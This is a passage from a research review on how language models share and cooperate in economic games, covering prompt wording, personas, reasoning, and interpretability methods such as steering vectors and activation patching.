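An instruction that states a goal should then remove most of the remaining generosity. The results from Horton and colleagues fit this, since "You only care about your own payoff" left almost none, but they used larger models and a game with only two options. The cleanest test would be to put their sentence into the prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave Llama. If giving dropped to nearly zero, the $22 would mostly reflect the meaning of an adjective. If it stayed around $20, either Llama isn't working out what the instruction implies or something else is keeping it generous.

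Results from Ferraz and colleagues suggest that stronger wording doesn't always make models more selfish. Even splits fell to about 18% under their second-harshest persona, which tends to put personal gain first, and to 17% under the harshest, which is ruthless. Most models had already stopped offering even splits under the milder of these two personas, and the few that still offered them barely reacted to the harsher one. It is unlikely that those few kept splitting evenly because they read the instruction too mildly.

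If a model told to be selfish usually keeps everything, random variation in its answers can only raise its average gift, because a dictator can't give less than nothing. The selfish characters in Phelps and Russell's dictator game gave 5% on average, but their median gift was zero. An even split in one answer out of ten would produce that average if the rest gave nothing. This pattern looks more like occasional stray answers than a weak but steady concern for the partner.

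Llama's 22% is also an average, so it could hide something similar. If Llama gave $10 with 70% probability and $50 with 30% probability, the average would be $22 even though it would never give $22. An operator who always took the most likely answer would see a gift of $10. Studies of residual giving should therefore report the most common answer alongside the average.

Ferraz and colleagues tried a low and a high setting for how randomly a model picks its words, and found almost no difference in how often proposers were fair. Phelps and Russell also found that this randomness had very little effect. The lapses therefore don't come mainly from it. Differences in incidental wording remain a plausible source, particularly in the experiment by Phelps and Russell, who varied the wording on purpose.

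The models were also trained on a great deal of behavioural economics, but their default choices don't seem to be reproductions of published results. If they were, they should resemble human choices most closely in the best-known experiments. The Charness and Rabin results are almost certainly in the training data of all four models that Horton and colleagues tested, yet without a stated preference the models chose quite differently from the original participants. To approximate the human choices, the researchers had to combine differently instructed copies of each model, and a little over half of each mixture consisted of copies told to maximize only their own payoff.

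The ultimatum responses in Ferraz and colleagues' study are further evidence against copying, because the models did not follow the human pattern. Responders could only accept or reject €8 out of €40. Among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points between the lowest and the highest scores on the dark trait. Among the models, it rose from 69% under the mildest persona to 92% under the middle one, then fell to 75% under the harshest.

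A quarter of the most ruthless responders therefore turned down free money, which left both players with less. Departures from self-interest under a selfish persona can evidently be spiteful or mistaken as well as generous. The model may also be imitating in a looser sense, predicting what a selfish character would do from stories and everyday descriptions of such people, and this is much harder to rule out. In practice it is nearly the same as interpreting "selfish" mildly, and giving the model an explicit goal instead of a character would help to detect both.

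The remaining possibility is concern for the other party, meaning only that the model's choices depend on how the other party fares. None of these experiments tested this directly under a selfish instruction. A test could keep the instruction fixed and vary how much the recipient gets for each dollar given. A model that put some weight on the recipient's welfare should give more often when the recipient gets four dollars per dollar given than when the recipient gets 25 cents. A model that merely output a number it associates with selfish people would give about the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues used both multipliers, but with neutral prompts.

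There is less evidence of concern for the other player in the newer models. GPT-5.1 offered the smallest amount allowed as soon as its persona was moderately selfish, although it would have received nothing if the offer had been rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 kept about 90% when it bargained with a selfless partner. GPT-5.2's near-even splits are the best remaining evidence of concern, but the other player could refuse, so they may only show that GPT-5.2 is easy to bargain down. A one-round dictator game with an explicit selfish goal would distinguish concern from weak bargaining.

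## Wordings and reasoning that remove the generosity

Models can cooperate even when the prompt gives them a selfish goal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave four models a system prompt that described them as rational agents whose goal was "to maximize your own cumulative payoff over many rounds". Each model then played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, replying with one word per round. Llama-3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round of every run. The smaller Llama-3 8B defected almost every time.

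Perfect cooperation under an explicitly selfish goal depended heavily on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the prompt, so it is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears.

### Renaming the actions

The original prompt named the game and stated that both players defect in equilibrium, where neither gains by switching alone, and that mutual cooperation would be efficient. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed these cues in steps. They deleted the statement about the equilibrium, then replaced the game's name with a neutral description, then doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In the last version, they renamed the two actions "Circle" and "Square".

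| Cooperation rate of the first player | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' cooperation barely changed until the labels did, then fell by about half or more. This looks more like confusion than selfishness, since a player who thought defection was the best move would have defected every time. The models also differed much more than the averages suggest. When they always had to choose their most likely answer, Qwen 72B cooperated in every round of the disguised game and Qwen 32B in only 8%.

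Llama 8B defected when the prompt named the game, cooperated about half the time when it didn't, and cooperated every time once the payoffs were larger. Neither selfishness nor generosity explains this, because the model's incentives were the same throughout. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that it had learned to defect in any game called the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the payoffs.

The models also played six newly generated social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen 72B cooperated in 0–1% of rounds, Qwen 32B in 4–11% and Llama 70B in 7–39%. Part of the drop in cooperation may come from the payoffs, because in two of the six games mutual cooperation earned each player only one point more per round than mutual defection. The models were not skilled selfish players even with neutral wording. Across 48 random games of various kinds, Qwen 72B's choices came close to an equilibrium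 in 42% of games, and Llama 70B's in none.

### Cooperation that pays

Cooperating with a copy of yourself for 50 rounds is also very profitable. Each cooperating model earned 150 points, while two players who always defected would have earned 50 each. A player who defects gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and, if the partner then stops cooperating for good, loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The prompt mentioned many rounds but no final one, so a model trying to maximise its own payoff had a good reason to cooperate.

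The larger models also treated a hostile partner as a selfish but patient player would. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired them with Llama 8B, which nearly always defected, they stopped cooperating almost at once, averaging no more than about three cooperative rounds out of 50. Two different large models paired with each other cooperated throughout. It is therefore unclear whether these models were resisting the selfish instruction.

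The label change partly answers this objection. A model that had calculated that cooperation earns a higher score over many rounds would have reached the same conclusion with the labels Circle and Square, so the three larger models probably weren't reasoning this way. But the word "Cooperate" may also help two self-interested players coordinate, because both can see from it which action benefits the pair. Without it, each has to infer this from the payoffs and hope that the other does too. A better test would be to keep the original labels and the selfish goal, but tell the models that there is only one round.

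A known last round also removes some of the generosity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models with neutral, randomised labels such as "Option J" and "Option F". In the ten-round games, the prompt stated the number of rounds. Overall cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

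Models with similar overall cooperation rates differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth, then never in the tenth, as a calculating player would. Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when no partner could reward or punish it. According to Affonso, people cooperate in 10–20% of such final rounds.

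Opus 4.6 may not have considered what the last round implies, as Affonso acknowledges. But it evidently doesn't need the word "Cooperate" to cooperate, so the dependence on labels in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, doesn't extend to all newer models. Affonso's example prompt contains no selfish goal, so the last-round figure for Opus 4.6 measures its default behavior. None of these experiments combined a selfish goal with a known last round.

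### Advising a player instead of being one

Strategy can't explain giving in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues described the game to their models in three ways. In the first, the model was the dictator and the pot was split "between us". In the second, they described Player A and Player B and told the model that it was Player A. In the third, they asked the model to help Player A decide. The table gives their regression estimates of the share offered.

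| Model | Advising Player A | Splitting a pot "between us" | Told it is Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

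(Gemma 3 offered nothing in all three versions.)

Scout and the two Mistral Small models offered about half as Player A and almost nothing as Player A's adviser. Cook and colleagues attribute this to perspective, but the adviser prompt also ends with a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. The other two prompts don't contain this selfish goal. The drop could therefore come from the goal, the role of adviser or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

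At the bottom of the table, Mistral v0.3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 still recommended giving away about half, although the prompt had just stated that points were all that mattered. This is bad advice for that goal, and the most giving under a stated goal in any dictator game discussed so far. Incompetence seems a more likely cause than concern for Player B, because all three are small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Phi 4 had already appeared to confuse this game with the ultimatum game.

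Cook and colleagues then disguised the game more thoroughly, a technique they call masking. In one version, a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, or sell it at full price if the buyer declines. The discount replaces the gift, and the mathematics stays the same. Both Llama 4 models recommended no discount, and most other models also moved towards zero. The researchers suggest that masking works partly because it stops models from recalling the academic literature on dictator games.

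However, a discount for a financial institution is an odd test of generosity, because even kind people would rarely sell currency below the market price for no reason. A model that offers no discount may no longer be treating the task as sharing with a person, rather than having become more selfish.

Other masks had less consistent effects. When a traveller asked how cheaply to sell leftover yen to someone they knew, Phi 4 recommended a discount of about half. None of the five models with published estimates treated a best friend significantly differently from an acquaintance, although a model that took the relationship into account would presumably have favoured the friend. Masking can evidently also add generosity. In a version about a landlord who could reduce a tenant's rent, Gemma 3 chose a reduction of about 13%, although it had offered nothing in the original game.

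Personas changed the offers much less. Cook and colleagues drew 60 fictional Americans from a dataset published by Nvidia and collected roughly 25,000 answers from each of seven models. One persona was a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas with Southern charm and "an occasional competitive streak". Differences between the personas explained about 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45% and justified the offer in accounting terms.

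The descriptions covered age, education, occupation and temperament, but none told the model to be selfish, so this result doesn't show that models resist selfish personas. Real secretaries and accountants don't differ enormously in how much they share, so a model that gives similar amounts as either may be portraying both accurately.

The last method changes the model's internal activity directly instead of changing the prompt. Cook and colleagues recorded the difference in a model's activity between prompts that called it "a rationally optimizing agent" and prompts that called it "a fair and equitable agent". They then added this difference, called a steering vector or control vector, to the model's activity or subtracted it while the model played the ordinary dictator game. In the four models they plotted, steering moved offers towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other.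 Even Gemma 3 started to share at extreme settings.

The three methods can't be ranked on a common scale, but masking and steering could both bring some models' offers close to zero, while these personas rarely changed the offers. Steering also allows finer control than masking, which took the researchers a lot of trial and error. However, steering requires access to a model's internals, which an operator who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

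### What the choice is about

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) added moral stakes to two standard games, the reverse of masking, which removes a decision's social meaning. In its simulation, MoralSim, nine models played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games against a partner that always cooperated or always defected. Defecting meant misreporting earnings to a business partner, violating users' privacy or choosing a polluting production process, except in a neutral version where the choice had no moral content. The models received no explicit goal.

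All nine models cooperated more when the choice had moral content. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68% and GPT-4o mini's from 33% to 76%, the highest rate, while Qwen3 235B's rose only from 0% to 8%. The models behaved best when misreporting would harm their own partner and worst when the victims were users outside the game. They also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the simulation early.

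When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the moral scores changed by only about 2 percentage points on average. The subject of the choice mattered far more than the wording.

Showing the payoffs can have the opposite effect to moral content. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares 14 models' choices in realistic stories with and without explicit payoffs. With payoffs, the models chose the option with the best total outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the similar game Chicken. The drop was 15–30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller models, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When the prompt contained payoffs but no story, the vast majority of models defected.

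An operator could easily remove a model's generosity without meaning to. A system prompt that lists margins and commissions for each possible action presents a decision about people as a table of payoffs, even though it contains no instruction to be selfish.

### Thinking before answering

The models that cooperated perfectly for Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had to answer immediately. When the researchers kept the selfish goal and the original labels but asked for step-by-step thinking first, cooperation collapsed. Llama 70B stopped cooperating almost completely. The averages for Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B were at most about 22% and 15%, though the 32B model's runs varied so much that some must have remained highly cooperative. (The paper reports a distance from mutual defection that runs from 0 to 2, and half of this distance is the highest average cooperation rate it allows. One passage describes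 Llama 70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on this measure it means the opposite.)

A third version told the models that they "may reason privately" and that the opponent wouldn't see their reasoning. Cooperation was higher and very erratic, reaching 47% for Llama 70B, 42% for Qwen 32B and 67% for Qwen 72B. This wording only permits reasoning, so the models may have reasoned less.

Reasoning can also reduce cooperation without any instruction to be selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o played a one-round public goods game in which four players each keep 100 points or contribute all of them. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. With five or six reasoning steps, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%.

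Noise alone can't explain the fall in cooperation from 96% to 33%. Almost any disturbance would lower such a high rate, but random answers would bring it only to about 50%. In one trial, GPT-4o ended a five-step plan by resolving to "ensure self-interest", though the prompt hadn't set that goal. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount. That result is weaker evidence, because a request to reconsider may itself imply that the first answer was wrong.

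Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
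| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning models still gave 28–42% in the dictator game, no less than people do, although that game makes it easiest to see that keeping everything earns the most. Cooperation collapsed in the two games where the other players might not cooperate. This suggests that reasoning does not simply make models selfish. A fair-minded but wary player would also share a sum it controls but refuse to hand 100 points to strangers who may keep theirs. The reasoning models may also have recognised the dilemmas and recalled the textbook answer.

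In three of the four comparisons, the models may differ in other ways besides reasoning. The cleanest comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because extended thinking is a setting on the same model. Its cooperation barely fell with extended thinking, but its gifts in the dictator game fell significantly, from 41% to 32%.

### Selfishness or attention to payoffs

Other comparisons within a single model are similarly mixed. In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of OpenAI's o3-mini play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which players could join a group whose members reward or punish one another. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 of 20 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

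Their comparison of different models suggests the opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2 tokens, compared with 13.7 to 18.7 for the four models not specially trained to reason. The two least cooperative models in MoralSim, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, are also reasoning models. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, cooperated more in the moral scenarios than DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with thinking turned off). Affonso likewise found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did.

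DeepSeek-R1's behaviour changed a lot with its instructions. It never cooperated in Li and Shirado's dilemmas and hardly ever in the neutral version of MoralSim. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 copies of it in a simulated city, where they chose between nine neighbourhoods, each most pleasant when half full. Each copy was told to consider both its own satisfaction and everyone's total satisfaction. About 52% of R1's moves then raised the total without benefiting the copy that moved, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for o3-mini, which had the same instructions.

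R1 therefore seems to pursue whichever payoffs the prompt makes important. Recent work on other reasoning models supports this reading. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 tended to respond more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models ended up close to mutual cooperation with generous partners and close to mutual defection with exploitative ones, while models without reasoning adjusted much less.

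Focusing on payoffs doesn't always increase earnings, however. Reasoning models in the *SODE* experiments often calculated the payoff from a single turn and defected, which reduced their earnings over the whole game. Li and Shirado observed the same problem in groups that played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned only 740. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more than at low effort but earned less (37 tokens per round instead of 44), presumably because its copies spent so much on punishing one another.

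Some reasoning models even compete when there is nothing to gain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents lost nothing by helping each other, yet OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini rarely used such language and still did badly, so the language didn't fully predict results. But withholding help in this setting looks like a habit of treating every interaction as a negotiation, since accurate tracking of payoffs can't explain it.

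Cooperation can also break down without any reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round but only 25% when shown 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated 100% of the time in both cases.

Reasoning seems to make models act more on payoffs, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that more reasoning makes them less prosocial. Reasoning models often consider only the payoffs of a single round, and they sometimes treat a game as a competition when it isn't one. When a prompt makes the group's welfare part of the goal, some reasoning models become very generous.

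Reasoning should make a selfish goal in the prompt more effective, and the results from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that it does. With the same goal, labels and payoffs, Llama 70B always cooperated when it gave one-word answers but almost never did when it had to think first. An operator who tested it only with one-word answers would have badly overestimated how much it would cooperate as an agent that reasons before it acts.

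## What inside the model carries the tendency

Changing the prompt can show when a model stops being generous, but not how it arrives at its answer. With open models, researchers can also record the model's internal activity while it plays a game, alter that activity, and see whether the answer changes. In small Llama models, they have found internal signals that raise or lower giving and cooperation. Whether these signals represent concern for the other player is much less clear, because they could also represent words and numbers such as "half", "50" or "Cooperate".

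### How researchers read and change a model's activity

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) explains how Llama 3.1 8B works, the model Zhang and colleagues tested. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists pass through 32 layers, and each layer calculates an adjustment to each list and adds it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each of the 128,256 tokens that could come next.

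Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so a change at layer 10 is still partly there at layer 30. Most methods for changing a model's behaviour from the inside rely on this.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each number is involved in many concepts. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) calls this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that helps separate the concepts. It learns to rebuild each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection. Each pattern is a feature, and its activation is how much of it the sum contains. One feature might be active mainly in sad passages, and another when the next word is likely to be "zero". According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the collection is not guaranteed to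 be complete.

The logit lens is a way to read a layer in the middle of the model. Researchers take the running total at layer 15, for example, and convert it into next-token probabilities as if layer 15 were the last. The model never outputs these probabilities, though, and later layers may use the same information for something else.

A signal that can be read from a model's activity may not affect its answer. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activity. They then replace part of its activity on a second prompt with the saved values and check whether the answer moves towards the one from the first prompt.

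Steering doesn't require a matching run for each answer, because researchers calculate the steering vector in advance. They add it to the running total while the model answers:

h′ = h + αf

Here h is the running total at some layer, f is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

### Features that raise or lower giving

Zhang and colleagues worked in four stages, starting from the matched prompts that made Llama give 49% as a generous decision maker and 22% as a selfish one. At each layer, they subtracted the activity at the end of the selfish prompt from the activity at the end of the generous one. They then scored each feature by how strongly it lined up with this difference:

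A = δ · d

Here δ is the difference and d is the feature's direction. The product is large and positive if the feature points towards the generous prompt, and large and negative if it points towards the selfish one. The researchers kept only features whose product was large and had the same sign on the original prompts and all eight variations, to avoid features that depended on one wording. They selected the top 2,048 of about 8.4 million features across the 32 layers. Most of the selected features were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

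In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues tried to work out what the features represent. They gave the model 90 questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic problems and logic puzzles, and 90 that call for a quicker judgement, such as whether a film review is positive. They ranked the features by which kind of question activated them more often, then took the top and bottom thirds, which gave 328 features linked to reasoning tasks and 327 linked to quick judgements. They call these System 2 and System 1 features, after the distinction in psychology between deliberate and automatic thinking. The other 1,393 features were in the middle third or rarely active on these questions.

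They also used the logit lens to find the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. By keyword, they classed features that promote words like "split" or "equal" as fairness and those that promote "zero" or "minimal" as self-interest. The fairness features were mostly linked to reasoning tasks, while the self-interest features appeared in both groups.

In the third stage, patching, the researchers ran the model under the generous prompt but set the 328 reasoning-linked features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. The same swap lowered giving by only 1.0 point for the quick-judgement features and 0.6 points for an equally large random sample of the unclassified features. Swaps in the opposite direction raised giving under the selfish prompt in a similar pattern.

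Zhang and colleagues combined the reasoning-linked and quick-judgement features into a steering vector and applied it under a neutral prompt. Steering towards generosity moved Llama's gifts towards an even split, and steering towards selfishness moved them towards zero. The same vector had similar effects in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered equally hard towards selfishness. Contributions to the public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved in the same directions.

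The features evidently affect more than one game. Cook and colleagues' steering vector transferred similarly in four other open models. They derived it from the currency-trader version of the dictator game and applied it to the ordinary version.

### What these features might represent

The evidence that the features represent generosity is weaker than the evidence that they affect giving. In every game where Zhang and colleagues steered the model, the more generous or fairer answer was also the larger number. In the ultimatum game, the responder states the smallest offer they would accept, and steering towards generosity made the model demand more. A generous responder would presumably accept less, so this result fits a preference for equal splits, or a push towards larger numbers, better than it fits concern for the other player.

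Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether the vector simply changes numerical answers. They applied it to three trick questions, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat costs $10 more and the two together cost $12. Steering hardly changed the answers, so the vector doesn't push every number up or down. But these are well-known puzzles with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so steering may have trouble moving the model away from either. A stricter placebo would be to have the model split $100 between two accounts of its own, where half would also be a natural answer but no other person would be involved.

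The link between fairness and deliberation may also have a simpler explanation. Arithmetic problems contain far more quantities than film reviews, so features for numbers and fractions would count as reasoning-linked even if they had nothing to do with deliberation. Such features would affect giving in this experiment because Llama had to answer with a single number. The keyword lists don't rule this out, since they count "half", "middle" and "50" as fairness and "low", "small" and "0" as self-interest.

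Layer depth may also matter, because features closer to the output may influence the answer more, whatever they represent. The reasoning-linked features were more common in layers 21–26 and the quick-judgement features in layers 13–20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are descriptive and don't establish that the model thinks in two human-like ways.

They also suggest that the model's giving may have more to do with avoiding bad feelings such as guilt than with seeking good ones, because about 90% of the emotion-related features promoted negative words. Their own patching results provide little support for this, since swapping these features had little effect on giving.

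### A late push towards "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to follow a choice through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the goal of maximising its own payoff, and the prompts described 5 to 24 earlier rounds in which both players had always defected. At each layer, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two actions, scaled to add up to 1.

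"Defect" scored higher than "Cooperate" until layer 23. "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 0.95 at layer 30, before the last layer reduced it to 0.39. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this rise a cooperative override. They also found an override in two larger models, where the last layers reversed less of it. In Qwen2.5 72B, the reading for "Cooperate" fell as low as 0.13 before jumping near the end.

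| | Peak reading for "Cooperate" | Final reading | Actual cooperation, one-word answers | Actual cooperation, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2% | 2% at most |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 100% | almost none |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.97 | 0.59 | 100% | about 15% at most |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the final correction corresponds to how the models play when they think step by step. Their argument depends on a misreading of Llama 70B's score for step-by-step play. The model with the highest final reading cooperated least.

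The readings fit the one-word answers better. The 8B model's reading is below half and it defects, while the two larger models' readings are above half and they cooperate. But the larger models' 100% cooperation rate comes from games in which nobody had defected, and the readings come after many rounds of mutual defection. Llama 70B's reading of 0.82 after such a history is hard to reconcile with how quickly it stopped cooperating against the 8B model.

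When the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, the 8B model switched from defecting to cooperating, but its final reading stayed between 0.36 and 0.39.

One likely reason is that the researchers took the reading when the model wasn't about to answer, so the reading compares two words the model wasn't about to write. The prompts asked the model to think step by step and left out the formatting that normally marks a chat message. The most likely continuation was "Please respond with your answer".

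The results on labels are more convincing, because they come from comparing readings with each other. Renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square" removed the late surge from the 8B model, and the same change had also disrupted the larger models' cooperation. The surge was also missing in six other games with neutral labels, including two in which the model cooperated when it always chose its most likely answer. The surge therefore seems to depend on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", but the model can cooperate without it.

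The researchers couldn't trace the surge to a few components. They switched off the five attention heads (parts of a layer that look up information from earlier tokens) that focused most on the opponent's past moves. This changed the final reading by only 0.04, compared with 0.22 when they switched off all 32 heads in layer 10. They tested only these heads, so others could still be responsible.

### Setting one direction by hand

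Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried to control the choice with a single direction, which they had extracted at layer 22 from the difference between two sets of prompts. Adding the direction at three layers with a strength of 10 raised the probability of "Cooperate" from 0.39 to 0.82, and subtracting it with a strength of 5 lowered the probability to less than 0.01. But the model's writing got visibly worse at +10, and it broke down into repetition at a strength of 20 in either direction.

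Clamping is a more precise intervention. It sets the amount of one direction to a fixed value and leaves the rest of the running total alone:

h′ = h + (c − h · v)v

Here v is the direction (a unit vector), h · v is how much of it h already contains, and c is the amount the researcher wants. If h contains 4 units and c is 30, clamping adds 26 units. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped h at one layer and only for the last token. As they raised c from −30 to 30 over 20 values, the probability of "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925.

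The text stayed fluent throughout, but at the highest setting the model continued the prompt with "Please make a decision, and we" rather than stating a decision to cooperate. The clamp had changed the relative odds of two words, but the model was still unlikely to write either one next.

A bigger problem appeared when the researchers extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts. The new directions were almost identical to one another but nearly at right angles to the original, and clamping them didn't produce the same control. They also clamped three random directions as a check.

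| Direction clamped | Probability of "Cooperate" at c = −30 | Probability of "Cooperate" at c = +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| New extraction A | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New extraction B | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| New extraction C | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Random 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Random 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Random 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Two of the three random directions changed the probability by 0.68 and 0.82 in absolute value, compared with 0.93 for the original direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos dismiss the random directions' effects as erratic and inconsistent in sign, and conclude that the original direction is special. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, because reversing it gives an equally random direction. Clamping this strongly can apparently flip the choice along many directions, so the result is weak evidence that the model stores a tendency to cooperate in this particular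 one.

The original direction doesn't seem to represent cooperation in general either. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Adding the supposedly cooperative direction made the model more likely to choose the hare.

### Steering the effect of a persona

Ma tried to change how much one attribute of a persona affects giving in the dictator game. Llama 3.1 8B played men and women aged 20 to 60 who could give another player up to $20. In half of the setups, they could also take money. The model passed a check of its arithmetic in 571 of 1,000 trials. It gave half in 65% of these and nothing in the rest. Female personas were slightly more likely to give, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

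To build the steering vector, Ma took the average difference in activity between female and male personas and removed its overlap with the other variables. Ma then kept only the part that lined up with the difference between giving $10 and giving nothing. Ma added this vector at 31 layers and 61 strengths, running 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations.

The female persona had a significant effect on giving in 320 combinations, or 17%. It increased giving in 315 of them, even in many where Ma had steered away from "female". The strength of the steering had almost no correlation with the size of the effect.

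Ma treats the 320 as successful manipulations but acknowledges that they show no clear pattern. They are also close to what one would expect if the steering did nothing. If the female persona always made giving slightly more likely, by about as much as it did without steering, then with this many trials the effect would be significant by chance in roughly a fifth of the combinations, nearly always in the positive direction. A lack of effect would also be unsurprising because Ma added the same vector for male and female personas, which should change how much both give rather than the difference between them.

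Ma's readings without steering are more useful. The direction for "give" versus "take" in the rules aligned almost perfectly with the direction for giving money, much more closely than the directions for gender or age did. Some of this overlap arises because the trials with the "give" wording also produced more gifts. Still, the result fits the behavioural evidence that wording affects these models' behaviour more than their assigned persona does.

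### Deliberation or trigger words

Zhang and colleagues connect fairness with deliberation, while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe a late push triggered by particular words. Both accounts could be true, because they concern different models, games and comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared two adjectives. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept a selfish goal in every prompt and changed the description of the game.

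The connection with deliberation has less support. Llama answered with one number and wrote out no reasoning, so there was little room for deliberation in the usual sense. Models that reason at length are also often less generous, as with the o1 models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, whereas they should be more generous if deliberation made models fairer.

The idea that the tendency depends on particular words is better supported because the effect appears in both behaviour and internal readings, but only for one pair of words in one game. The dictator game doesn't contain the word "Cooperate", so something else must lead Llama to give 46% by default. The word "divide" might similarly suggest an even split. The variation with "allocate" doesn't rule this out, because that word also suggests both players should get something.

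Both accounts may describe the stage at which a model selects its answer. The reasoning-linked features with the largest effect on Llama's giving were concentrated in layers 21–26, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered at layers 20–24. Changing the activity there could make the model answer "50" or "Cooperate" without changing whatever inclines it toward that answer.

Neither experiment identifies what keeps a model giving after a selfish instruction. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that differ between the generous and selfish prompts. If the $22 that Llama still gave away came from features equally active under both, their method would have missed them. A direct test would be to switch off features under the selfish prompt and see which ones reduce the $22 to zero.

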